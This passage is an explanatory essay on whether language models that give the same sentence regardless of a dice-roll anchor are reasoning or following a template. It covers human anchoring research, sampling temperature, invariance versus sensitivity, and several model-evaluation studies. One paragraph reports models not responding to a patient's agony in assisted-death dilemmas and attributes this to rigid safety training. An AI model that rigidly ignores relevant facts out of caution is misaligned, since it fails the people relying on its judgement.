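# Do uniform answers from language models show good judgement or a failure to weigh the case?

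## What a stock answer is and why the anchoring test raises the question

A stock answer is one that a language model gives in nearly the same form to many different prompts of one kind. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and a prompt is the text that a user gives it to continue.) Suppose a prompt describes a woman who has stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, mentions that someone has just thrown a pair of dice and got a total of 3, and asks the model to sentence her. The model answers six months on probation. In a fresh conversation, another prompt gives the same description with a dice total of 9, and the model again answers six months on probation.

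Some people take this result as a sign of anchor-independent reasoning, meaning that the model reached six months from the facts of the case and the dice did not affect its answer. Others suspect a template, a response pattern that the model learned in training and produces when it sees certain surface features in the prompt, without checking that the pattern fits the case. If they are right, the word "shoplifting" was enough to produce the answer of six months, whatever else the description contained.

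Why dice, of all things? They come from experiments on people, and those experiments are the reason anyone finds the model's indifference interesting.

### Anchoring in people

An anchor is a number, shown before a judgement, that may pull the judgement towards it. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

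A common way to measure the effect is to divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. Here that gives 20/55, or about 36%. A value of 0% would mean the wheel had no effect, and 100% would mean the estimates moved as much as the anchors did.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them, adjust towards a sensible value, and stop too early. The starting number can also be one they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, so the group that saw the small numbers first started lower.

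An error in a criminal sentence does more harm than a bad guess about the United Nations. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether legal professionals would do any better. Englich's review of this research, *Blind or Biased?* (2006), describes the procedure in some detail.

In one experiment, the participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. They read the file of the twelve-time shoplifter and the relevant passages of the German penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random and reflected no judicial expertise. They rated the demand as too low, too high or just right, then put themselves in the role of the judge and set a sentence. Sentences ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation,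 and were higher among participants who had seen the nine-month demand.

Participants in the earlier experiment may not have believed the instructions, so in the next one junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal cases in court produced the number themselves. They threw a pair of dice and wrote the total on their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that every throw came to 3 or 9. Afterwards, 79% said that the number was not relevant to their decision, but those who threw a 9 gave higher sentences than those who threw a 3.

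The most widely circulated figures for the size of that effect come from a passage by Kahneman, reproduced on the quotation site Quotosaurus. The average sentence was eight months after a roll of 9 and five months after a roll of 3. The sentences differed by three months and the anchors by six, which gives an effect of 50%. Kahneman describes the dice-throwers as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, but Englich calls them "junior lawyers". Her description is safer because she helped run the experiment.

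Englich and her co-authors favour explaining how a number that people know to be meaningless could affect sentencing by what is called selective accessibility. On this account, a judge deciding whether nine months is too much briefly considers it as a possibility, which brings to mind the facts that would justify it. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the judge sets a sentence. In a further experiment, consistent with this explanation, participants threw the dice and then sorted words as quickly as they could into incriminating and exculpatory ones. They sorted the incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one.

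A rival account, scale distortion, holds that the anchor doesn't change a person's view of the case, only how they translate "fairly serious" into months. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, conclude that the evidence favours neither account. The difference matters for the shoplifting model because, if anchors work by influencing which facts come to mind, they would have very little effect on a judge who consulted no facts.

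### How solid the human result is

Anchoring is well established in general, but less so for numbers that are openly random. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The latter presumably compared a high anchor with a low one, so the two effects add up. Both averages are sizeable, though there were signs of publication bias, meaning that positive results are more likely to be published than null ones. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor make a difference, whereas Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had found that expertise did not reduce the effect.

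A broader meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, likewise reports an effect that stays large after a correction for publication bias. But it reports evidence of a smaller effect, or none, when the anchor is a random number or when participants have an incentive to be accurate. This raises doubts about the wheel and dice experiments in particular, because their anchors are random. A model that ignores dice may therefore be passing an easier test than the courtroom experiments suggest.

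Anchors that look less absurd do influence judges in large samples. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than six hundred trial judges in three countries. A plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a "court TV show" affected the damages judges awarded. Judges also imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years, although the unit has nothing to do with what the defendant did.

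### Why an unmoved answer looks like an achievement

These judges fell short of the standard that Rachlinski and colleagues state, which is that a sentence should depend on the facts and the applicable law, and not on the judge's mood, the time of day or the previous case. By that standard, a dice total is an irrelevant detail, meaning a fact that should not change the answer. The prosecutors, judges and junior lawyers in the German experiments knew this. They had the penal code in front of them, and most of those who threw dice said the number didn't matter. Englich reports that in related experiments, the more experienced professionals felt much surer of their sentences but were just as biased.

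The human sentences for the same file also varied, from an acquittal to twelve months on probation. Unwanted variation among judgements of the same case is called noise, whereas bias is a shared error in one direction. A model that gives six months after either a 3 or a 9 looks better than trained lawyers on both noise and bias.

However, the comparison depends on the assumption that whoever resists the anchor has considered the case. People rarely question this when a judge gives a shoplifter the same sentence regardless of the dice. But a language model might give the same sentence without considering the case, and the way these systems produce text does not settle the question.

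### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and starts the next step.

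A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likelier tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

At *T* = 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between those probabilities, and higher temperatures shrink them. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always picks the most likely token.

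For a worked example, take two invented models that have reached the point in the shoplifting answer where the number of months goes, and let each number be a single token. Model A gives "six" a probability of 90%, "five" 6% and "eight" 4%. Model B gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. The favourite answer is the same, but the models differ greatly in certainty, that is, in how much of the probability is concentrated on the favourite (whether or not the favourite is right). The chance of getting "six" on a single run is then:

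| Temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 37% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 46% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

So the same prompt can give varied or identical answers, depending partly on the model and partly on the temperature the experimenter chose. At temperature 1, Model A would answer "six" in all ten runs about 35% of the time, and Model B would do so about once in ten thousand tries. Ten identical answers are therefore decent evidence of high certainty at temperature 1, but not at temperature 0, where Model B would give them too.

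Temperature 0 can also hide an anchoring effect. Suppose a dice total of 9 lowers Model A's probability for "six" from 90% to 55% and raises "eight" from 4% to 40%. That is a large shift towards the anchor, but "six" is still the most likely answer, so a study that records one answer per prompt at temperature 0 will get six months both times and report no effect.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The program samples every token of that reasoning as well, so two runs can reason quite differently and still reach the same number. A model can also write a seemingly new paragraph about mitigating circumstances each time and still end with the same six months. Readers cannot tell from the final number alone which of these happened.

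### Three kinds of sameness

"The model always gives the same answer" can mean three different things, and they call for different experiments.

Repeat consistency means that a model gives the same answer when the same prompt is run many times. The experimenter changes nothing between runs, so only sampling can make the answers differ. High repeat consistency rules out sampling noise but does not show that the answer is good, since a program that only printed "six months" would also be perfectly consistent.

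The dice test checks for invariance, which means that the answer stays the same when only irrelevant details change. It uses a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in only one detail, here a dice roll of 3 or 9. Failing the test is a defect by the standard that Rachlinski and colleagues set out. A fair judge would pass, but so would the program that prints "six months".

Answers can also stay the same across relevant changes. A detail is relevant if, by the standard governing the case, it ought to be able to change the answer. The twelve thefts in the shoplifting file are an obvious candidate, so one might change the prompt to make this the woman's first offence. One might also have her threaten a cashier with a knife on the way out. If the answer moves in the right direction and by a fitting amount, the model is sensitive to these details. If it stays at six months in every version, the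 model starts to look like the printing program.

People can also fail to weigh the facts of a case. Englich reports an experiment, again with a shoplifting case, that paired a high or low demand from the prosecutor with either the three strongest or the three weakest defence arguments, as rated beforehand by experienced judges. The demand affected the sentences the professionals gave, though it should not have, while the quality of the arguments had no effect, even though the participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones when asked. Recognising a relevant fact is therefore a separate step from using it.

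A typical dice study of a language model would run the prompt with the 3 twenty times and the prompt with the 9 twenty times. If all forty answers are six months, the study has clear evidence of repeat consistency and invariance. But both anchor-independent reasoning and a template would produce forty identical answers. The two explanations predict different answers for the first-time thief and the woman with the knife. Anchoring studies often include neither prompt, because they are designed to measure the effect of a number and don't need to vary anything else.

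## Ignoring irrelevant details and responding to relevant ones

Some notation helps to pin down what a dice study measures and what it leaves out.

The details of a case are either relevant, *r* (the twelve thefts, a knife), or irrelevant, *a* (the dice). A judge, whether a person or a program, is a function *J*(*r*, *a*) that turns these details into an answer. The correct answer *y*(*r*) depends only on the relevant details, by definition. A language model samples its answers, so for a model *J* is the average answer over many runs.

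A judge is invariant if, for every *r* and any two irrelevant details *a* and *a′*,

*J*(*r*, *a*) = *J*(*r*, *a′*)

A judge is sensitive if, whenever *r* and *r′* deserve different answers,

*J*(*r′*, *a*) − *J*(*r*, *a*) ≈ *y*(*r′*) − *y*(*r*)

The second condition covers both the direction and the size of the change. For the program that only prints "six months", *J*(*r*, *a*) = 6 in every case. Its answer stays the same whether the dice or the facts change, so it is invariant to the dice but also insensitive to the facts.

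Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply the same pair of conditions to language models that grade texts. Their invariance score *S* is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and their sensitivity score *R* is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. They prove that a judge could have any pair of values between 0 and 1 for *S* and *R*. A judge that never changes its verdict gets *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes it after every edit gets *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Averaging the two scores would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues never report *R* without *S*.

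Psychologists have long described human judgement in similar terms. As *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, a weighted sum of cues usually predicts people's judgements quite well. For sentencing, the sum might be

*J* = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × (deserved sentence) + *w*₂ × (anchor)

A good judge has *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. The dice test estimates *w*₂ and provides no information about *w*₁.

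### An anchored judge who beats an unanchored one

Suppose four cases deserve sentences of 2, 4, 8 and 12 months, and each comes up three times, once with each anchor: 3, 6 and 9 months. Judge A always gives the right sentence. Judge B always gives 6 months. Judge C starts from the right sentence and adds 0.3 × (anchor − 6), which lowers it by 0.9 months when the anchor is 3 and raises it by 0.9 months when the anchor is 9.

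| Deserved sentence | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C, anchor 3 | Judge C, anchor 6 | Judge C, anchor 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3.1 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 11.1 | 12 | 12.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

B's errors are 4, 2, 2 and 6 months, which average 3.5. C's errors average (0.9 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6 months. On the usual measure of anchoring, A and B both score 0% and C scores 1.8/6 = 30%. A study that reports only this measure would rank B equal to A and above C, even though C's sentence is closer to the right one than B's in all twelve combinations of case and anchor.

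B would be the better judge only if C's sentence moved more than 1.75 times as far as the anchor did. The three anchors lie 2 months from 6 on average, so with a pull of *k* in place of 0.3, C's mean error is 2*k* months, which reaches B's 3.5 months at *k* = 1.75. With the 50% effect that Kahneman reported for the dice experiment, C's mean error is 1 month.

B's errors are also harder to notice. B's sentences average 6 months and the deserved sentences average 6.5. A court that checked only these averages would find B half a month too lenient and miss that the defendant who deserves 2 months is serving 6.

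C does better on these numbers because the cases differ so much. If the four cases deserved 5, 6, 6 and 7 months, B's mean error would be 0.5 and it would narrowly beat C. Giving a constant answer adds little error when the cases are nearly alike, and a study that uses a single case cannot measure how much it adds.

The example also shows a weakness in counting changes. C's sentence changes whenever the anchor or the case changes, so C scores *S* = 0 and *R* = 1, just like the judge that changes its verdict after any edit. Counting is adequate for verdicts such as "guilty" and "not guilty", but for sentences in months one has to measure how far the answers move.

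### Both scores for actual models

Most tests of language models as judges cover only invariance. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of a thousand short cases, first as written and then with distractions: an unrelated story, some irrelevant details or an old chat history. They compared the lists using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, against about 0.61 for lists drawn from unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues take this as good news about the models, but they point out that a model producing generic lists would look perfectly invariant without being sensitive to anything.

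Chen and colleagues tested whether seven models ignored irrelevant edits and responded to relevant ones when judging if a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The relevant edits made the claim overreach, for example by widening it from one place to all places or by deleting a "may". The irrelevant edits changed only the formatting, word order or tone. The researchers asked each model for a grade and chose the cut-off between verdicts so that at least 90% of the irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged. At that setting, the average scores were *S* = 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits and *R* = 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

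The high invariance is therefore partly due to the experimenters' choices. The main finding is that, on average, the models missed about two in three of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. The seven models were mostly small or cheap, so stronger ones may well do better. Still, Llama 4 Scout's profile, with an invariance of 0.979, is close to judge B's.

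### Repeating an answer and getting it right

Judge B also has perfect repeat consistency, but it is wrong in all four cases. Actual models can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 30 confidentiality agreements. They chose one statement for each agreement, such as a claim that the recipient may make copies, and asked each system twelve times whether the agreement supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it.

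OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same label all twelve times on 28 of the 30 contracts, and six of those 28 labels (21%) were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 25 contracts, and one of those 25 labels (4%) was wrong. The more consistent model can therefore be the one with more persistent errors. Thirty contracts are too few to rank the two models, though, and their accuracy on the full test of 2,091 judgements was almost equal, at about 82%.

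Those twelve answers mix repeat consistency with invariance, because Zhang and colleagues used four layouts of the request, three times each. In a follow-up, they sent an identical request twelve times. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label every time on all 30 contracts, but five of the labels were wrong, and repetition alone could not show which five. Sonnet gave the same label every time on 29 contracts when the request was identical but on only 23 when the layout varied, so a model that is very stable under repetition can be noticeably less stable under changes that shouldn't matter.

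Repetition is still some evidence of correctness. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through documents. When a model took at most two different routes across the ten runs, it was right on 82–87% of the questions. With four or more routes the figure fell to 41–65%. Much of this gap arises because easy questions produce both steady behaviour and right answers. After a statistical correction for difficulty, the link remained for three of the models but vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have been consistently right too often for the method to detect one. And on 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, the behaviour was steady and the answer was wrong. (Mehta's scoring marked some correct answers as wrong because they used a different form of a name, so the true share is probably a little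 lower.)

How much a repeated answer proves therefore depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes, and measuring that requires cases with known answers. Taking a majority vote among the runs removes occasional errors, but not an error the model makes every time. Zhang and colleagues found that voting over three answers changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and sometimes lowered it.

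### When several models agree

One model's repetition proves little, but agreement among different models would be more convincing if they made their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using five openly available models with two styles of prompt each to make ten judges that picked the better of two responses to a prompt. On 1,133 pairs with known answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means one judge's mistakes are no guide to another's and 1 means the two always err together.

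To see what this does to the evidence, let *n* be the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. The number of independent judges that would pin down the average error rate equally well is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten judges and *ρ* = 0.206, this gives 10/2.85, or about 3.5. Each additional judge of the same kind raises the result by less, and no number of judges can raise it above 1/*ρ*, which here is just under 5.

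On this dataset, judges built from related models shared no more errors than the rest did, so using each model twice probably doesn't explain the correlation. Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Mistakes in the answer key may be part of the cause, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on any pair where the key is wrong.

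Hossain and colleagues warn that the figure of 3.5 doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, or mean that three or four of the judges could replace the ten. The three strong models had only 1.4 judges' worth of independent evidence between them, yet their majority was right 93% of the time. The correlation between judges does lower how much confidence their agreement should add. If ten models all gave the shoplifter six months, they might have weighed the same facts or learned the same habit from similar training text, and counting votes would not show which.

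### Who decides which details are relevant

The definitions assume that someone has already sorted the details into *r* and *a*. The size of an edit doesn't show which group a detail belongs to, since changing a single word can matter a great deal and rewriting a paragraph may not matter at all. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) treats a model's indifference to dramatic changes in its input as a sign that the model is an untrustworthy judge. That inference is fair for judge B, but judge A would be just as indifferent to a dramatic change such as an anchor of nine million.

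*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) shows how easy it is to confuse relevant edits with irrelevant ones. It describes how models change their answers after trivial alterations, such as new labels for the options. It also lists a puzzle about what a character believes is inside a container, which models can fail when the container becomes transparent. But that change is relevant, because the character can now see inside. A model that fails the new version has probably kept its answer to the old one, so it is reacting too little to the edit rather than too much.

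Chen and colleagues argue that relevance depends on the criterion. An informal tone matters when judging whether the tone is suitable, but not when judging whether a claim fits its evidence. They didn't let a model sort the edits by relevance, since that would mean testing models against models. Instead, three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. For most types of edit, two annotators agreed on more than 85% of the pairs. When the edit only described something in more detail, they agreed on 40%. In a later batch of 46 pairs of this and similar types, one annotator thought 32 of the edits changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped this type of edit from their scores under a rule they had fixed beforehand.

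That rule is sensible, but it limits the scores to details that people agree about, whereas lawyers in court argue mostly about disputed ones. Kilov and colleagues checked less thoroughly. A model wrote the irrelevant details, and two experts who read 30 of the altered cases agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. This is reassuring about additions designed to be irrelevant, but less so about details that reasonable people would weigh differently.

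Some disagreements are about which details should matter. Many people who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas of this sort. Replacing a stranger with someone close made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke the rule. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need to ignore such ties while a personal assistant may need to respect them. If so, whether the same shift in a model's answers shows good judgement would depend on the model's role.

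An anchor can be relevant. The prosecutor's demand in the German experiments was irrelevant because participants knew it was random. A real prosecutor has read the file and may know what nearby courts impose, so a judge could reasonably give the demand some weight. Judge C's pull of 0.3 would then have to be assessed differently.

These disputes affect judge C more than judge B. Whether C is biased depends on whether the anchor belongs in *a*. B fails the sensitivity condition under any standard that gives at least two of the cases different answers. A critic of uniform answers therefore needs to find only one pair of cases that clearly deserve different treatment, without settling every question of relevance.

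### Cases that no further detail should move

Finding such a pair takes some care, because a detail can matter in general without mattering in the case at hand. Suppose the law caps the sentence at 12 months, and write the deserved sentence as

*y* = min(12, *s*)

where *s* is what the facts would justify without the cap. If one set of facts gives *s* = 14 and a worse set gives *s* = 20, both defendants should get 12 months. Such a case is saturated: the answer has reached a limit, and further details pointing the same way should not move it. Acquittals work similarly at the other end. If the shop's camera shows that someone else took the goods, the woman's twelve earlier thefts should add nothing to her sentence.

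In a saturated case, a judge can give uniform answers whether they weigh every detail or none. Sauter and Schirmer found signs of saturation among the people they surveyed. Nearly everyone made the right choice when it seemed obvious, whatever details the experimenters added. People's answers also changed little when the added detail was redundant, such as a description of someone's distress in a case that was already a matter of life and death. Language models often changed their answers in these same cases, and Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models struggle to weigh moral details as people do.

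That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, which comes from reading 20 dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer themselves note that the models often started from a more cautious answer than people did. If 95% of people would break a rule in an emergency, another reason to break it can raise that figure by 5 points at most, while a model that starts at 40% can shift much further. The model's first answer may be the mistake, and the shift may bring it closer to the human answer.

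The pattern reversed in dilemmas about assisted death, where a description of the patient's agony changed people's answers but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' lack of response to rigid safety training. People evidently did not treat those cases as settled, so saturation is a poor explanation for the models' unchanged answers.

Cases away from the limit distinguish saturation from a constant answer. With the 12-month cap, judge A gives the same sentence for *s* = 14 and *s* = 20 but a lower one for *s* = 5, whereas judge B gives 6 months for all three. A test of sensitivity therefore needs pairs of cases whose correct answers differ, and someone has to establish that they do before running the model. Twelve thefts and thirteen probably make a poor pair. Twelve thefts and a first offence make a better one, unless the law sets a flat penalty for every theft.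 In that case the uniformity comes from the law and has to be justified separately.

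## The argument that an unmoved answer shows reasoning independent of the anchor

The case for reading an unmoved answer as good judgement rests on three premises:

1. The model gives the same answer under every anchor.
2. This sameness reflects the model's underlying preferences, and not the way the experimenter read off the answers.
3. The best explanation of such steady preferences is that the model judged the case on its facts.

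If all three hold, the model has shown anchor-independent reasoning. ("Preferences" here means only the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. The argument doesn't need the model to want anything.)

Running the shoplifting prompt with every dice total shows whether the answers are the same. Repeating each prompt also gives some support to the claim about preferences, because if a roll of 9 made the model lean towards eight months, the model would sometimes give that answer at temperature 1.

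Two points support inferring reasoning from steady preferences. First, steadiness is not automatic. A model cannot leave out the dice total, because it computes every probability from text that includes the total, and some models' answers do shift when an unrelated number appears in the prompt. Second, the German judges' and prosecutors' sentences did shift. A model whose answer stays the same is apparently doing something they failed to do, and the obvious candidate is basing the sentence on the facts.

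The contrast with experts supports this argument less than it seems to, though, because on the selective accessibility account, a judge who consulted no facts would also be unaffected by the dice roll.

### Whether models ignore anchors

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. For 60 questions, the model first judged whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then gave its own estimate. For the other 40, an unrelated number came before the question. In one, the model read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then had to estimate the weight of a pelican.

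The researchers generally ran each question 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and also passed a minimum size. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 60.5%:

| Model | Higher-or-lower questions | Unrelated-number questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (smallest tested) | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
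| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

(The totals leave out questions on which a model gave too few usable answers.)

With unrelated numbers, the best model changed its answer on two questions out of 40, which is close to what the argument requires. It changed its answer on a third of the questions where it had to consider the anchor first. The lawyers who threw dice also had to rate the anchor before they chose a sentence, so a prompt that only mentions dice is an easier test than the one they failed.

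An older study shows that a repeated answer proves little about the influence of anchors. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, put 62 questions from a prediction game to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, thirty times each at a temperature of 0.8. When the prompt contained a relevant fact but no anchor, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number in all thirty runs for 78 of 108 combinations of model and question.

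The answers moved when Lou and Sun added an anchor. On one question, GPT-4 had given the same number thirty times. When two versions of the prompt quoted expert predictions 150,000 apart, its average answers also differed by exactly 150,000. Following an expert may be sensible, but GPT-4 still did so when told to ignore the prediction, with a gap of about 137,000. So a model can give nearly identical answers each time it gets the same prompt and still shift almost fully with the anchor.

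Current models do better, at least with numbers that are openly random. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to a random-number generator and others to a reliable source, as the earlier benchmark AnchorBench also does. The prompts with random numbers also asked whether the true answer was higher or lower than the number, so this was the harder kind of test.

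Jhang measured the pull on a logarithmic scale:

*AI* = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to them. When the models gave a single estimate, random numbers had only small average effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The index was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, and 0.946 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Jhang's planned tests did not confirm an effect of random numbers on Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, though he warns that this does not establish that there is none. The 2026 journal version of Lou and Sun's paper, as Jhang summarises it, does report persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models.

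### Jev's puzzles and Jev's sentences

The study closest to the original dice experiment concerns Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI that reads text but doesn't write any. The user describes a situation, asks a question and lists the possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking.

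Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev in the days around 1 October 2026 for their paper *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* They began with nine short puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 pence, not the 10 pence that first comes to mind. They gave Jev each puzzle 500 times, and it chose the right option every time.

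The next case, about a shoplifter, followed a line stating the sum of two dice. Jev spread its probability over a scale from 3 to 9 months, and Imperatrice and colleagues took the average of the scale, weighted by those probabilities, as the sentence. The sentence was 6.248 months after a 3 and 6.550 months after a 9, again with 500 responses each. The difference of 0.302 months is small, but its confidence interval, from 0.287 to 0.318, rules out chance.

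The junior lawyers' averages were 5.28 and 7.81 months, which Kahneman rounded to five and eight. On the usual measure, the dice had a 42% effect on the lawyers and a 5% effect on Jev, so Jev was far less affected but not unmoved. Jev's sentence fell slightly as the dice total rose from 2 to 4 and mostly rose after that, so the effect was not a plain pull towards the anchor.

Jev may have resisted the anchor partly because it had little preference among the possible sentences. TypeSafe's confidence score is 100% when all the probability sits on one option and about zero when the probability is spread as widely as in an even distribution. For the shoplifter, the score never exceeded 17.6%, and it was 0.8% after a dice total of 12. On the puzzles, it averaged above 85%. An even spread over a scale from 3 to 9 months averages 6 months, which is close to Jev's answer for every dice total.

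### How much a run of identical answers proves

Suppose a language model does give six months in all 100 runs after a roll of 9. If it gave some other answer with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 runs this is about 3%. For 20 runs it is 14%, and for 500 runs 0.6%.

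If a model had a 3% chance of giving another answer, and that answer were always nine months, the average sentence would rise by only 0.09 months. A hundred identical runs under each anchor are therefore good evidence against a large shift at the temperature the experimenter used. The calculation doesn't apply at temperature 0, where identical answers are guaranteed.

### What the final answer can hide

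Jev's perfect score on the puzzles and its shifting sentences come from different ways of reading its output. For the puzzles, Imperatrice and colleagues counted only the most probable option. For the sentences, they averaged over all the probabilities, so even a slight shift showed up.

Counting only Jev's favourite answers can hide large shifts in the probabilities behind them. In another experiment, Jev was asked whether to invest in an unattractive project, with or without money already spent on it. Its favourite answer was "no" in all 2,000 responses. Yet past spending raised the probability of "yes" from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the classic version of the problem, and from 0% to about 9% in a reworded one. The shift was larger in a problem that described the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In its classic version, the loss wording raised the probability of the risky option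 by 34 percentage points on average, but the share of responses that chose it rose only from 0% to 3%.

Rounding can also hide a shift or exaggerate it. Jev's sentence was 6.248 months after an anchor of 3, 6.550 after a 9 and 6.811 after a 12. Rounded to whole months, the sentences after a 9 and a 12 are both seven. The sentence after a 3 rounds to six, so its gap of 0.3 months from the sentence after a 9 becomes a whole month. On a scale of 3, 6 and 9 months, all three would round to six.

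SynAnchors has a subtler form of the same problem. Before comparing the answers, Huang and colleagues removed the largest 15% and the smallest 15%, as earlier psychologists had done to limit the influence of extreme answers. Suppose 90 of 100 runs give six months and the other ten give the anchor, nine months. Trimming removes all ten, so the anchor appears to have had no effect.

Their minimum shift for the higher-or-lower questions was also high, because the gap between the median estimates had to exceed 40% of the gap between the anchors. With anchors of 3 and 9 months, the shift had to exceed 2.4 months, so the lawyers' shift of 2.53 months would only just have qualified. The measures can also overcount anchoring, because they don't distinguish shifts toward the anchor from shifts away from it. The percentages in the table are best read as rough estimates of how often large shifts occurred.

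A defender of the argument could reply that courts impose sentences, not probabilities, so a shift in the probabilities that doesn't change the sentence is harmless. That may be right for some uses, though Imperatrice and colleagues point out that software often acts on the probability itself, for instance by passing a customer to a human whenever the probability falls below 80%. Even where the shift is harmless, the argument is about how the model reached its answer, and the dice played a part in that if they changed the probabilities.

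It is not always clear which reading shows the underlying preference. Jhang also asked each model for five estimates with weights, and averaged them. The random anchors then had quite different effects:

| Model | Index, one estimate | Index, five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 |

An index of 0.946 means that the typical estimate after the high anchor was about 2.15 times the estimate after the low one, while the anchors differed by a factor of 2.25. Asking for five estimates cut this ratio to about 1.3. For gpt-oss-120b, the same request raised the ratio from about 1.03 to 1.17, so single estimates alone would have made the model look nearly immune. These are descriptive averages that Jhang did not set out to confirm, and asking for five estimates may change the model's behaviour as well as reveal it. But they make it hard to treat the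 answer to any one form of question as the model's preference.

### Comparing anchors with no anchor

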